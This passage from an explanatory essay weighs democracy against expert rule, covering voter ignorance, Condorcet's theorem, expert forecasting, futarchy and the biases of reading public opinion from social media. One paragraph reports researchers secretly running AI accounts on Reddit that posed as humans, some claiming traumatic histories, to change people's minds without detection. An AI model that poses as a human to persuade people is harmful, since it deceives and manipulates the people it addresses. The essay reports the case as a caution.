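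In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall (2017) collected all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, the president's party did half a percentage point worse in counties with an attack, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. They then ran the New Jersey comparison on nearly 600 state elections with no shark attacks. In 32 percent of them, the gap between coastal and inland counties was at least as large as the one in New Jersey, and in 27 percent it was statistically significant.

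In their reply, *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, Achen and Bartels (2018) say that they never expected an ordinary shark attack to matter, but the 1916 attacks ruined a tourist season and people explicitly blamed Wilson. They also say it is no surprise that coastal and inland counties often vote differently, since many things influence elections. That is true, but it helps their critics, because if coastal counties often swing by three points for other reasons, a three-point swing in four counties is weak evidence that the attacks caused it.

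Other findings of this kind have weakened as well. One well-known study found that the party in office did better when a local college football team won in the days before an election. In the JOP Blog's *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, Fowler and Pablo Montagnes report that most estimates from newly added data point the other way. A reply, *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?* (2023), accepts that the evidence is weaker than earlier research suggested but says that these critics overstate their case. For *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events* (2021), Müller and Kneafsey compared almost a century of Irish election results with sports results, and Müller concludes that matches don't swing elections there.

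Even if floods do affect votes, voters need not be irrational, as *Learning about Voter Rationality* helps to explain. Suppose that voters in many towns slightly prefer their mayors to the challengers. In a dry year nothing tests the mayors, and they all win. In a wet year the levees hold in half the towns and fail in the other half, and voters in the flooded towns reasonably vote their mayors out. Mayors as a group do worse in wet years, although nobody has blamed them for the rain. This argument doesn't make it rational to blame the president for shark attacks, but there is little evidence that voters who do so decide elections.

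### Condorcet's theorem

Defenders of democracy also have a mathematical argument, that a large group can judge well even if its members don't. The French mathematician Condorcet published it in 1785. Suppose that an odd number *n* of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter independently picks the correct one with probability *p*. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of

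C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, it approaches 0.

If each voter is right 51 percent of the time, a majority vote among 1,001 of them is right about 74 percent of the time, and among 10,001 about 98 percent. The larger group does better because its expected number of correct votes is 100 above half, while chance typically moves the count by only 50. In the smaller group, the expected number is only ten above half, and chance typically moves the count by about 16. About 4,100 such voters would match a single expert who is right nine times in ten. But if each voter is right 49 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 26 percent of the time with 1,001 voters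 and about 2 percent with 10,001.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that voters judge independently. Suppose that on one question in five a false story spreads and lowers everybody's chance of being right to 45 percent, while on the other four their chance is 52.5 percent. The average voter is still right 51 percent of the time. But a majority of 10,001 voters will get almost all of the questions affected by a false story wrong and almost all of the rest right, so its success rate is about 80 percent instead of 98. Adding a million voters would not raise that rate, because they would have heard the same story.

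Condorcet's jury theorem therefore doesn't show whether democracies decide well. Under its assumptions, majority voting magnifies any small tendency among voters, whether toward the right answer or the wrong one, and Caplan argues that on economic questions voters tend toward the wrong one. The theorem also applies only to questions with two options and a correct answer, which excludes much of politics.

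### Does diversity beat ability?

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, puts more weight on discussion than on counting votes. She argues that a group needs people who think differently, because they can help one another past points where each would get stuck alone. In the film *12 Angry Men*, one of her examples, a juror who grew up in a slum knows how people hold a switchblade, and the better-educated jurors don't. Nobody can know beforehand whose experience a future problem will require, so she thinks the safest course is to include everyone, or a random sample if the group is too large.

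She draws on a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who ran a simulation and proved a theorem that Page later named "diversity trumps ability". The simulation places 2,000 points in a circle and gives each a random value. A problem solver is a list of three step lengths between 1 and 20. It checks the points at those distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps helps. A team of ten lists picked at random from the 6,840 possible ones found higher values than a team of the ten that did best alone.

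In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson reproduced this result but rejected the conclusion. Her lists show fairly clearly why the random team won. Three of her ten best solvers use the same step lengths (6, 10 and 17) in different orders, and the whole team uses only ten different lengths. One of her random teams uses 19 of the possible 20, so it has many more ways to get unstuck.

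Thompson says that the benefit comes from randomness, not diversity. When she chose teams to score as high as possible on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, those teams did worse than the typical random team. This is a fair criticism of the measure, which counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though both lists check the same three distances. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a team benefits from having more places to look.

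Her criticism of the theorem is more serious. Its assumptions guarantee that any one solver sometimes gets stuck and that all the solvers together never do. It also allows unlimited copies of each solver. With six solvers, a random draw of fifty will almost certainly include all six and so find the answer. The best fifty out of 10,000 random draws will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best solver, which sometimes gets stuck. The random group wins because the theorem compares all the solvers with one solver copied fifty times, whereas real experts differ from one another.

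The model also assumes that everyone can recognise a better answer when they see it. That is reasonable for a jury deciding who held the knife, but much less so for a parliament deciding on a tax, where people disagree about what would count as better. Because the values in the simulation are random, skill on one problem does not predict skill on the next, so the simulation contains no experts in the usual sense. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise* examines less random problems and finds that the advantage of diverse groups depends on the kind of problem. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier findings that diversity matters more for estimating quantities, while ability tends to matter more for hard technical problems.

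A weaker version of Landemore's argument is still sound. Officials who have all had similar careers will miss things that bus passengers and night-shift workers know. That is a good reason to consult the public widely, and technocrats who want feedback can agree with it. But the Hong-Page theorem doesn't prove that the public would decide better than officials who had listened to them.

### Compared with whom?

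Voters' ignorance is real and seems to be expensive in disaster spending, but it supports expert rule only if experts do better on the same questions. Engineers clearly know more than voters about how high a levee should be. It is less certain that economists can predict how cutting a tariff will affect a town, and whether the town should suffer so that people elsewhere can buy cheaper goods is not a technical question. Condorcet's warning about shared errors also applies to experts, because nine economists with the same training may provide far fewer than nine independent opinions.

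The best evidence that voters judge policy badly also supports a smaller remedy than abolishing elections. If voters undervalue levees, a legislature can delegate building them to an independent agency with a fixed budget.

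## Do experts know enough to govern?

Caplan judged voters by comparing their answers with economists' answers. This works only if the economists know the answers, and expert rule requires officials to know much more than a survey covers. There are three theoretical arguments that experts can't know that much, and one long study measured how well they do.

### Knowledge that never reaches the ministry

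In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning. He conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, but he thought an economy depends just as much on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat has just come free.

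People can't simply send this knowledge to a ministry. Much of it is out of date within days, and statistics lump together things whose differences in location or quality may matter to the decision. A ministry may know that 4,000 lorries are empty tonight without knowing that one of them is in Leeds and has a working refrigerator. Some knowledge is also useful only if the person who has it makes the decision or helps make it. Hayek concluded that planners have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

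That person also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and Hayek thought prices provided enough of that information. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of firms use less of it without needing to know which of the two happened.

Technology has weakened part of this argument. O'Reilly imagined buses that follow the positions of passengers' phones, which would use information no planner had in 1945. But a phone's position doesn't reveal that its owner would walk ten minutes to a stop in June but not on a dark evening in January. The owner may not know that until she has to choose. Prices don't solve every problem either, because nobody sells a quiet street or a river that doesn't flood.

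Hayek's argument is about where decisions are made, regardless of who appoints the people making them. An elected parliament that set quotas for tin would face the same problem as a committee of engineers, and unelected rulers who left tin to the market would avoid it.

### What governments leave out

The political scientist James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments do damage when they change society to match their simplified descriptions of it. A government can't tax or vaccinate people it can't find, so it gives them fixed surnames, maps their land and standardises their measures. Scott called this making society "legible", and every such scheme leaves things out.

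Scott's opening example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters who thought of a wood as a quantity of timber replaced mixed forests with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first generation grew very well. Later ones did worse, with production falling by 20 to 30 percent according to an estimate he quotes. The foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. Peasants also lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the foresters' accounts.

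The people who bear such losses often struggle to describe them. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* that the planner of a grid of apartment blocks can easily list its advantages, such as short commutes and fast traffic, while residents can say only that it wouldn't feel like home. Government by survey can miss these losses, because the planner will write a question about commuting times but probably won't think of one about the feel of a street.

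Scott thought simplification led to the worst disasters only when combined with rulers who had too much faith in scientific design, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. Elections and a free press make the last two conditions less likely, so his argument, unlike Hayek's, counts against unelected experts in particular.

### People who think differently

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman argued in *Power Without Knowledge* (2019) that experts can't reliably predict how people will respond to a policy. Moore (2021), in *Architects and Engineers*, lists the four things Friedman thinks a policymaker has to know: which social problems are real and widespread, what causes them, what would reduce them, and what drawbacks the remedy would have, including unintended effects. The last three require predicting behaviour, which depends on what people believe.

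Economists usually predict behaviour from incentives. Suppose a city offers households $1,000 to insulate their walls. Some people will take the money. Others will think it's a scam, believe that insulation causes damp, or wait for a better offer next year. An economist who knows the size of the payment but not these beliefs will wrongly predict how many households accept, and may not realise he is missing anything. Friedman calls this radical ignorance, meaning that one doesn't know what one doesn't know.

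The economist Glen Weyl describes a damaging policy failure in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019). In the decades after the Second World War, economists noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and governments tried to use this pattern to keep people in work. Businesses and workers came to expect the inflation and raised prices and wages to match. In the 1970s, several countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time. Economists worked out what had gone wrong and central banks changed their methods, so experts did learn from the failure, but it took them about a decade.

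Friedman's argument shows that predictions can fail, but not how often they do. He accepts that shared norms can make people predictable, and some responses are very reliable. For example, cigarette sales nearly always fall when cigarette taxes rise.

He also applies the argument to everyone who sees politics as a way to solve social problems. He calls an ordinary voter with a plan for cheaper housing a "citizen-technocrat", and considers that voter just as ignorant as the economist. He criticises Caplan for treating economists' opinions as facts that voters wilfully ignore. His own remedy is "exitocracy", in which the state relies where it can on people's ability to leave one school, insurer or employer for another. A parent can judge her child's school much better than she can judge education policy.

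Moore objects that somebody still has to design the rules of competition and decide which problems to leave to it. He gives the example of a private flood wall, which protects one property by sending the water next door. Whether to treat floods as a private problem is itself a policy question, and Friedman's experts would have to answer it with the same limited knowledge.

### How well do experts forecast?

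The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years testing experts' predictions. He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts, according to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007). The experts typically gave a probability for each of three possible outcomes, such as a country's economy growing by less than 1.75 percent, by more than 3.25 percent, or by something in between.

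Jason Collins explains the scoring in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. Calibration measures whether events that an expert calls 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. Discrimination measures whether the expert gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Tetlock compared the experts with a "chimp" that gave each answer one chance in three, a rule that predicted more of the same, and statistical models.

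On average, the experts were barely more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than the rule. The statistical models did best. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with the journalist Dan Gardner, about 15 percent of the events to which experts gave little or no chance happened, while about 27 percent of the events they considered certain did not.

The experts could have got these results despite knowing a good deal, because overconfidence can cancel out the benefit of knowledge. A common scoring method adds up the squared errors on all three answers, so lower is better. The chimp always scores 0.67. An expert who gives 80 percent to one answer and 10 percent to each of the others scores 0.06 when her favourite is right and 1.46 when it is wrong. To match the chimp, she has to be right about 57 percent of the time. If she is right half the time,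 she knows much more than the chimp, which would be right a third of the time, but she still scores worse.

Experience and qualifications made little difference to the accuracy of forecasts, but style of thinking mattered. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's division of thinkers into hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. The hedgehogs explained everything with a favourite theory and were very sure of themselves. The foxes, who combined ideas from different places and often changed their minds, made better forecasts. When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59 percent of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them.

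This makes it harder to choose the right experts. Tetlock thinks hedgehogs do better on television because a confident story is more entertaining than a list of caveats. A government that appoints famous experts may well get the worse forecasters.

The foxes, however, overestimated the likelihood of detailed scenarios more than other experts did. Tetlock asked some experts how likely Canada was to break up, then asked them to assign probabilities to a detailed set of scenarios. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the experts' totals averaged 1.58 and the foxes' averaged 2.09, because each vivid story seemed plausible when considered alone. Khanna wants scenario planners throughout the government. They may help officials prepare for surprises, but this experiment suggests that they could make forecasts worse.

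Caplan thinks Tetlock was too hard on the experts. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, he argues that Tetlock left out easy questions, which experts would have answered well, and made random guessing more accurate by offering only reasonable answers. He also points out that the one group of ordinary people in the study, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, did far worse than the experts and worse than random guessing. So the study doesn't support the idea that the public would forecast better than experts.

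Tschoegl and Armstrong emphasise that well-informed people outside a field forecast about as well as its specialists. Gardner and Tetlock, in their essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), write that knowledge beyond roughly the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist* does little to improve forecasts. Choosing rulers by their doctorates would therefore give a government little extra foresight about wars, elections and recessions, though it might help a lot on other questions. Tetlock didn't ask engineers whether a levee would hold, or doctors whether a vaccine would work, and on those questions specialists clearly know more than people who read the news.

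### Weyl and Alexander on technocracy

Weyl and Alexander disagree about how much the failures of experts prove. Weyl defines technocracy as the view that most of government should be left to experts trained in formal methods of "optimizing" social outcomes. Under this view, the public judges the results but has little say in how the experts achieve them. It can contribute only through formats the experts have designed, such as votes, bets and likes. This definition covers an economist who advises an elected government as well as one who rules.

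He argues that every formal model leaves something out, and that people with similar training and social backgrounds tend to leave out the same things. His examples include the Soviet famine in Ukraine in the early 1930s, the planned city of Brasília, the rapid privatisation of Eastern Europe, and the regulators who failed to see the 2008 financial crisis coming. Outsiders often see the trouble first but can't express it in the experts' terms. He adds that experts communicate with each other through papers, seminars and arguments, rather than votes and likes. If they need all that to understand one another, they are unlikely to learn everything they need to know about the public from complaint counts or satisfaction scores.

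Weyl would keep experts but have them design systems that outsiders can understand and criticise, even if the systems then work a little less well on paper. He uses "legibility" to mean that citizens can easily understand the state's plans, which is nearly the opposite of what James Scott meant by the word. Scott worried about states making their citizens easy to read.

Alexander replied that critics of technocracy keep choosing the same failures. He listed five other cases, described in deliberately hostile language: compulsory vaccination, school desegregation, the American interstate highways, climate science and coronavirus lockdowns. In each, experts or officials pressed for a policy that many ordinary people opposed, and he thinks the experts were broadly right. On climate, he argues, the United States left the decision to democratic politics and got a worse result.

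He also argued that Weyl's examples don't fit Weyl's definition. Robert Moses, who drove highways through New York, had no training in city planning, and nobody chose the Soviet leaders on merit. The architect Oscar Niemeyer didn't build a modernist village and an ordinary one to see which worked better before he designed Brasília. Alexander thinks "technocracy" mixes up five separate questions:

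- whether change comes from planners or evolves by itself;
- whether a fixed rule or somebody's judgment settles a case;
- how democratic the government is;
- whether expert or popular opinion prevails;
- whether officials consult the people a policy affects.

Alexander was most interested in rules and judgment. A rule limits the people who apply it. For example, a formula that divides a state into compact electoral districts may favour one party slightly, but much less than that party's politicians would if they drew the map. He cites research in which a simple formula diagnosed psychosis better than doctors did, and even doctors who could see the formula's answer usually did worse than the formula alone. Tetlock's statistical models similarly beat his experts, though Alexander isn't sure that the medical result carries over to policy. He also notes that an election is a rule, because it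 counts votes without anyone judging which side is wiser.

In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl admitted that he had misunderstood some of the people he criticised, and pointed out that he designs such rules for a living. But he objected to two of the counterexamples. He argued that experts had hardly invented desegregation, since community activists had campaigned for it for decades. He also thought Taiwan had handled Covid best, partly under a digital minister, Audrey Tang, who rejected the technocratic style. He accused Alexander of reducing democracy to one person, one vote, when it also involves people explaining themselves to others who think differently.

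They still disagree about how much public argument can improve a technical design. Weyl's main recent example is radio spectrum auctions, where he thinks complicated rules hid flaws that insiders could exploit. Alexander doubts that public debate would improve the rules, and expects it to produce slogans. He also asks what "democratic feedback" would mean for an agency regulating cigarettes, and whether it would involve a suggestion box or inviting some smokers to headquarters. Weyl is right that outsiders notice things that experts miss, but he doesn't give much of an answer to Alexander's question.

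Neither Alexander's nor Weyl's examples show that experts would do well without elections. Britain's elected parliament made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853, and in 1898, after decades of protest, it allowed parents to refuse for reasons of conscience. Congress paid for the interstates. Unelected judges did rule against school segregation in 1954, but ten years later only about 2 percent of Black children in the South went to school with white children. Integration sped up after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Alexander's best cases therefore support having elected governments delegate to experts. The worst disaster on Weyl's list, the famine under Stalin, happened in a dictatorship that punished people for reporting bad news, although many historians think Stalin knew more about the famine than Weyl suggests.

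### Can experts learn as they go?

A defender of expert rule can answer that elected politicians don't know any better. Hayek's and Friedman's arguments apply to them too, and most ministers have less training than the officials who advise them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks these arguments alone justify elections. The arguments make a better case for governments of every kind to attempt less, or to let local people decide more.

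Another answer is that experts don't need to predict a policy's effects if they can test it. A ministry can try a new way of teaching reading in 100 schools chosen at random, compare them with 100 others, and drop the method if it fails. Gardner and Tetlock recommend many small experiments for this reason. A randomized trial also deals with part of Friedman's problem, because it can show how people respond even if nobody understands what they were thinking.

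But Weyl warns that policies which succeed in small trials sometimes fail when governments expand them. In Kenya, Tessa Bold and colleagues tested a programme that gave schools an extra teacher on a short contract. A charity ran it in some schools and the government ran it in others, with the schools assigned at random. Test scores rose only where the charity ran it. Officials who had seen only the charity's results would have expected the national programme to work. Governments can't properly test some policies at all, because a country has only one exchange rate, for example, and the full effects of a pension reform take forty years to appear.

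Governments could also choose better forecasters. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency started a tournament in which five teams predicted political and economic events. Tetlock's team won. It called the most accurate 2 percent of its volunteers superforecasters and had them work together. They stayed ahead in later years, though many had no professional background in the subjects they forecast. The economist John Kay notes in *Teams of foxes make the best forecasts, but expert hedgehogs can help* (2016) that governments and businesses still prefer the hedgehogs' stories.

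So we can find people with good judgment by scoring their forecasts. But this supports a different kind of technocracy from Khanna's, which promotes officials for their careers and management experience. Most of the tournament's questions also had answers within about a year, and in Tetlock's earlier study the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events five years away. Forecasters can therefore help least with long-term planning, which Khanna considers a great strength of technocrats.

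### Voting on goals and betting on policies

The economist Robin Hanson would replace experts' judgment with a betting market. In *Futarchy*, he proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which might include income, health, leisure and the environment. Speculators would then bet on which policies would raise it. If the market clearly estimated that a proposal would increase welfare, it would become law.

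Hanson argues against simply putting the current experts in charge, because they might do what is good for themselves and, after some time in power, would no longer be the people who knew most. In a market, anyone with better information can profit by using it, and people who overrate their knowledge lose money until they stop. His examples include betting odds that predicted American elections better than polls, and an internal market at Hewlett-Packard that predicted printer sales better than the company's official forecasts.

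Suppose the proposal is a new rail line and the welfare index runs from 0 to 100. Traders buy contracts that will pay one cent for every point on the index in five years. In one market the bets count only if the government builds the line, and in the other only if it doesn't. The price settles at 64 cents in the first market and 54 in the second. Traders seem to expect the line to raise welfare by ten points, so the government builds it, and everyone in the second market gets their money back. If the index is at 66 after five years, someone who paid 64 cents makes two cents.

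The line could still be a bad idea. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that such prices show what traders expect to see alongside a policy, which need not be what the policy causes. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely. Without the line, the index will be 70 after a boom and 50 after a slump, and the line would lower it by two points in either case. Ministers see tax receipts before anybody else does, and they can still withdraw the proposal. They go ahead 80 percent of the time if a boom is coming and 20 percent of the time if a slump is. News that they are building the line therefore means that a boom is 80 percent likely, and the fair prices are

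if built: 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 48 = 64

if not built: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54.

These are the prices that seemed to favour the line. Even if every trader knows that the line does harm, one who priced the contracts on that basis alone would lose money.

Automatic decisions don't necessarily solve the problem. Dynomight imagines a market that will flip one of two coins, whichever has the higher price, and pay a dollar for heads. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Coin A is the better bet for a single flip. But if traders expect somebody to find out which kind of coin B is before the market closes, they will pay more for B. If B always lands heads, they win. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the market flips A instead, and they get their money back. When Bolton Bailey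 ran a version of this as a real market, traders bid B far above A.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the thought experiment and the real experiment both gave badly biased prices. He says this happens when new information arrives after traders set the prices but before the decision, and that governments can avoid it by letting insiders trade, announcing the timing of a decision just before making it, and using the prices at that moment. This would work for the rail line. Once the prices reflected the tax receipts, they would be 68 and 70 cents before a boom, or 48 and 50 before a slump, and would favor rejecting the line either way. Another fix is to make some decisions at random, since a coin toss reveals nothing about the economy, but then the government would sometimes have to build a line that it expected to do harm.

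Dynomight doubts that the problem is so easily solved, because a trader can also learn from the market's final price. Even so, the remaining bias might be small, and a city could test futarchy on minor decisions before anyone proposed it for a country. Finding enough traders may be harder. Alexander complains in *Mantic Monday* that sports betting is so lucrative that prediction markets have little reason to offer long-range or conditional questions.

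Futarchy is also a poor argument for abolishing elections, since Hanson relies on elected representatives to define welfare. That job would be very political, because a rail line might raise an index that weighted travel time heavily but lower one that gave more weight to public debt. The traders would have to accept whichever index the representatives chose.

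## Do social media posts show what the public wants?

Khanna wants officials to learn citizens' priorities from social media. His critic at Swissinfo asked what officials should make of a mostly negative Facebook discussion of immigration. Before deciding whether to follow it, they need to know whether it reflects what the public thinks, which it may not even if every post is sincere.

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 600 support a plan to admit more foreign workers and 400 oppose it. Five percent of the supporters post about it once each, which makes 30 posts. Twenty percent of the opponents post three times each, which makes 240. An official who reads all 270 posts will find that 89 percent are hostile, and may conclude that most of the town opposes the plan when 60 percent support it.

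Counting each person once helps a little. Among the people who posted, 30 are supporters and 80 are opponents, so 73 percent are opponents, still far above the true 40 percent. If the official knew that 5 percent of supporters and 20 percent of opponents post, she could calculate the true totals of 600 supporters (30 / 0.05) and 400 opponents (80 / 0.20). But to learn those rates she would have to ask a sample of the whole town, including the 890 people who posted nothing, what they think, and that survey would already tell her what the public wants.

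### Who uses a platform, and who posts

Social media sites attract different groups of people, so an official who reads only one site sees an unrepresentative sample of the public. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), 84 percent of American adults use YouTube and 71 percent use Facebook, but only 10 percent use X, formerly Twitter, every day. About 80 percent of adults under 30 use Instagram, compared with 19 percent of those 65 and over. About four in ten college graduates use Reddit, compared with 15 percent of people with no education beyond high school.

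The mix of people who post also changes over time, and a government could mistake this for a change in public opinion. In *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, Törnberg (2025) used two large national surveys of how people had voted and how often they posted about politics. He estimates that in 2020, Democratic voters' share of political posts on Twitter was about 45 percentage points higher than Republican voters' share. By 2024 Republicans had a small lead, a swing of about 50 points, while the presidential vote swung by only about six. X users still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024, but the Democrats among them posted much less than before. The 50-point figure is approximate because people gave only rough reports of how often they posted, but the difference between the two swings is too large for this to explain.

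Some users left Twitter. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (2026) compares Twitter's users in 2020 and 2024 with those of Bluesky, a smaller rival. The combined users of Twitter and Bluesky in 2024 had much the same mix of political views as Twitter's users in 2020.

A small minority of users writes most of what appears on social media. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of Facebook comments, cites a rule of thumb that 90 percent of people in an online community only read, 9 percent comment or edit, and 1 percent create the content. Attention can be just as concentrated. In *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026), 81 of 8,148 accounts attracted 61.5 percent of all engagement.

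This does more harm because the most active users don't think like everybody else. Törnberg's surveys asked people to rate each American party from 0 to 100, and he used the gap between the two ratings to measure hostility between the parties' supporters. People with larger gaps posted about politics more often on both Facebook and X. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) finds that the most active 1 percent of commenters on news stories were more likely than less active ones to post hateful comments. *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (2026) finds that supporters of independence made up 67 percent of the most active users in the Twitter debate over Catalan independence, while pro-independence parties have won between about 43 and 52 percent of the vote in Catalan elections since 2015.

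Better design doesn't entirely remove the problem. In X's Community Notes system, volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so a large faction shouldn't be able to push one through by itself. But *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that the most active raters are much more polarized than the rest, and that leaving out even a small fraction of them in simulations substantially changes which notes appear.

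### Ranking and fake accounts

Platforms then decide which posts people see. In a 2025 study, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm picked for several hundred users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62 percent of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of those in the chronological feed. Users didn't prefer the political posts it picked. The algorithm favoured posts likely to get replies, likes and shares, and people often reply to things that annoy them.

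Suppose each hostile post in the town gets 200 views and each friendly one gets 100. Then 94 percent of the views go to hostile posts, and an official who checks what is trending will get an even more distorted picture than one who counts the posts.

It is less clear whether ranking posts changes what people believe. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* cites surveys in Italy that recorded more polarization after Facebook began in 2018 to favour posts that people interacted with. It also cites an experiment during the 2020 American election that removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Those users saw much less political news, but their political attitudes stayed the same. Ranking may therefore have a worse effect on officials than on ordinary users, who don't have to infer a nation's wishes from their feeds.

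Some posts don't come from members of the public. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over four months, sometimes posing as people with traumatic histories. According to the researchers' draft paper, no one on the forum said they suspected that AI had written the comments.

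Such accounts can write far more than people do. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) describes a social network for AI programs only, where 47,379 of them wrote about 2.8 million comments in 23 days. The network indicates how little effort it now takes to produce comments in bulk, though it isn't evidence of deception, because the programs weren't pretending to be human. In the town, a company that wanted cheap labour could set up 100 accounts and have each post ten friendly messages. Posts about the plan would then go from 89 percent hostile to 81 percent supportive (1,030 of 1,270) without anyone in the town changing their mind.

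Governments also fabricate social media posts. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million a year. Using leaked emails from one district's propaganda office, they found that most of the posts praised the country or changed the subject instead of arguing with critics. If a central government judges local officials by public opinion online, those officials have a good reason to fake favorable posts.

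### What people write when the government is reading

Checking everyone's identity would keep out most fake accounts, but it would also let the government see who wrote what. Some people would then stop posting, and others would write things they didn't believe. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's views in public out of fear or social pressure.

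In a study published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick asked people in China directly about the Communist Party, and more than 90 percent expressed support. They also ran a list experiment, which hides individual answers. People in one random group read a few harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in another random group do the same with a list that adds one sensitive statement. If the averages are 1.4 and 2.0, about 60 percent of the second group must agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which people they are. With this method, support for the party fell to between 50 and 70 percent. Even that may be too high, because some people won't trust the method to hide their answers.

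Fear would distort the immigration debate as well. Suppose the government backs the plan for foreign workers and punishes a few critics, and the share of opponents who post falls from 20 percent to 1 percent. Only four opponents still post, with 12 posts between them, against 30 from supporters. The official now sees that 71 percent of posts are favourable, up from 11 percent. That is closer to the true level of support, 60 percent, but only by luck, and another arrest or two would push it higher. Even if China's censors take criticism seriously, as Khanna reportedly believes, they will get less honest criticism after punishing people for it.

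Pressure to delete posts can come from individuals as well as the state. Nieman Reports' *Generation Discord*, an account of the 2025 uprising in Nepal, describes how some of the young organisers deleted their posts after other people harassed them.

Polling stations guard against both fake identities and fear of reprisal. An official checks each voter's identity, and the voter then marks the ballot in private. Public posts can't easily offer both protections, because whoever verifies an author's identity can usually link the author to the opinion. Anonymous surveys come closer, as long as people trust the pollster.

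### Why more posts don't help

These errors would not average out if the government collected more posts. A city of a million people with the same habits as the town would produce 270,000 posts, and 89 percent of them would still be hostile.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how large such errors are. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, considers any collection of records from which someone calculates an average, such as the share of people who hold a view. The error in that average is

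*r* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ.

Here *f* is the share of the population on record, and σ measures how much people differ. For a yes-or-no question, σ is 0.5 when people split evenly. The important term is *r*, the correlation between being on record and holding the view. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to post, *r* is zero and so is the error. A properly random sample keeps *r* tiny, though not exactly zero. The equation assumes that people report their views truthfully, so preference falsification adds to the error.

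Meng also calculates an effective sample size, which is the number of people in a simple random sample that would typically be just as far off. It is roughly

[*f*/(1 − *f*)] × [1/*r*²].

He estimated *r* from a large survey before the 2016 American presidential election. For people who planned to vote for Donald Trump, it was about −0.005, meaning they were very slightly less likely than others to report their choice. If 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, report whom they support, the first bracket is about 0.0101 and the second is 40,000. Their answers are then about as accurate as 400 answers from a random sample.

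In an evenly divided country, a correlation of 0.005 would mean that 95 out of every 10,000 Trump supporters answered, compared with 105 out of every 10,000 other people. That small difference is enough to put his support 2.5 percentage points too low. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers is less than a tenth of a point, so a researcher who trusted it would be almost certain of a wrong number. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which more data makes researchers more confident in a biased estimate.

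The formula uses the share of the population that the posts cover, not the number of posts. With *r* fixed, doubling that share from 1 to 2 percent raises the effective sample size only from about 400 to about 800, while halving *r* would quadruple it. If *r* were 0.05, answers from half of all American voters, about 115 million people, would give an estimate no more accurate than answers from 400 randomly chosen voters.

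The town's result is much worse than any of these. With 110 of 1,000 people on record, *f* is 0.11 and *r* is about −0.23, so the effective sample size is about two. The official would learn about as much by asking two people picked at random from the electoral register.

Nobody can calculate *r* from the posts alone, because they contain nothing about the people who didn't post. Meng could estimate it because the election showed how people actually voted. A government that abolished elections would lose this check on its data. It could still compare posts with careful random surveys, but it would have no count of the whole electorate to check the surveys against.

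### The vaccine surveys

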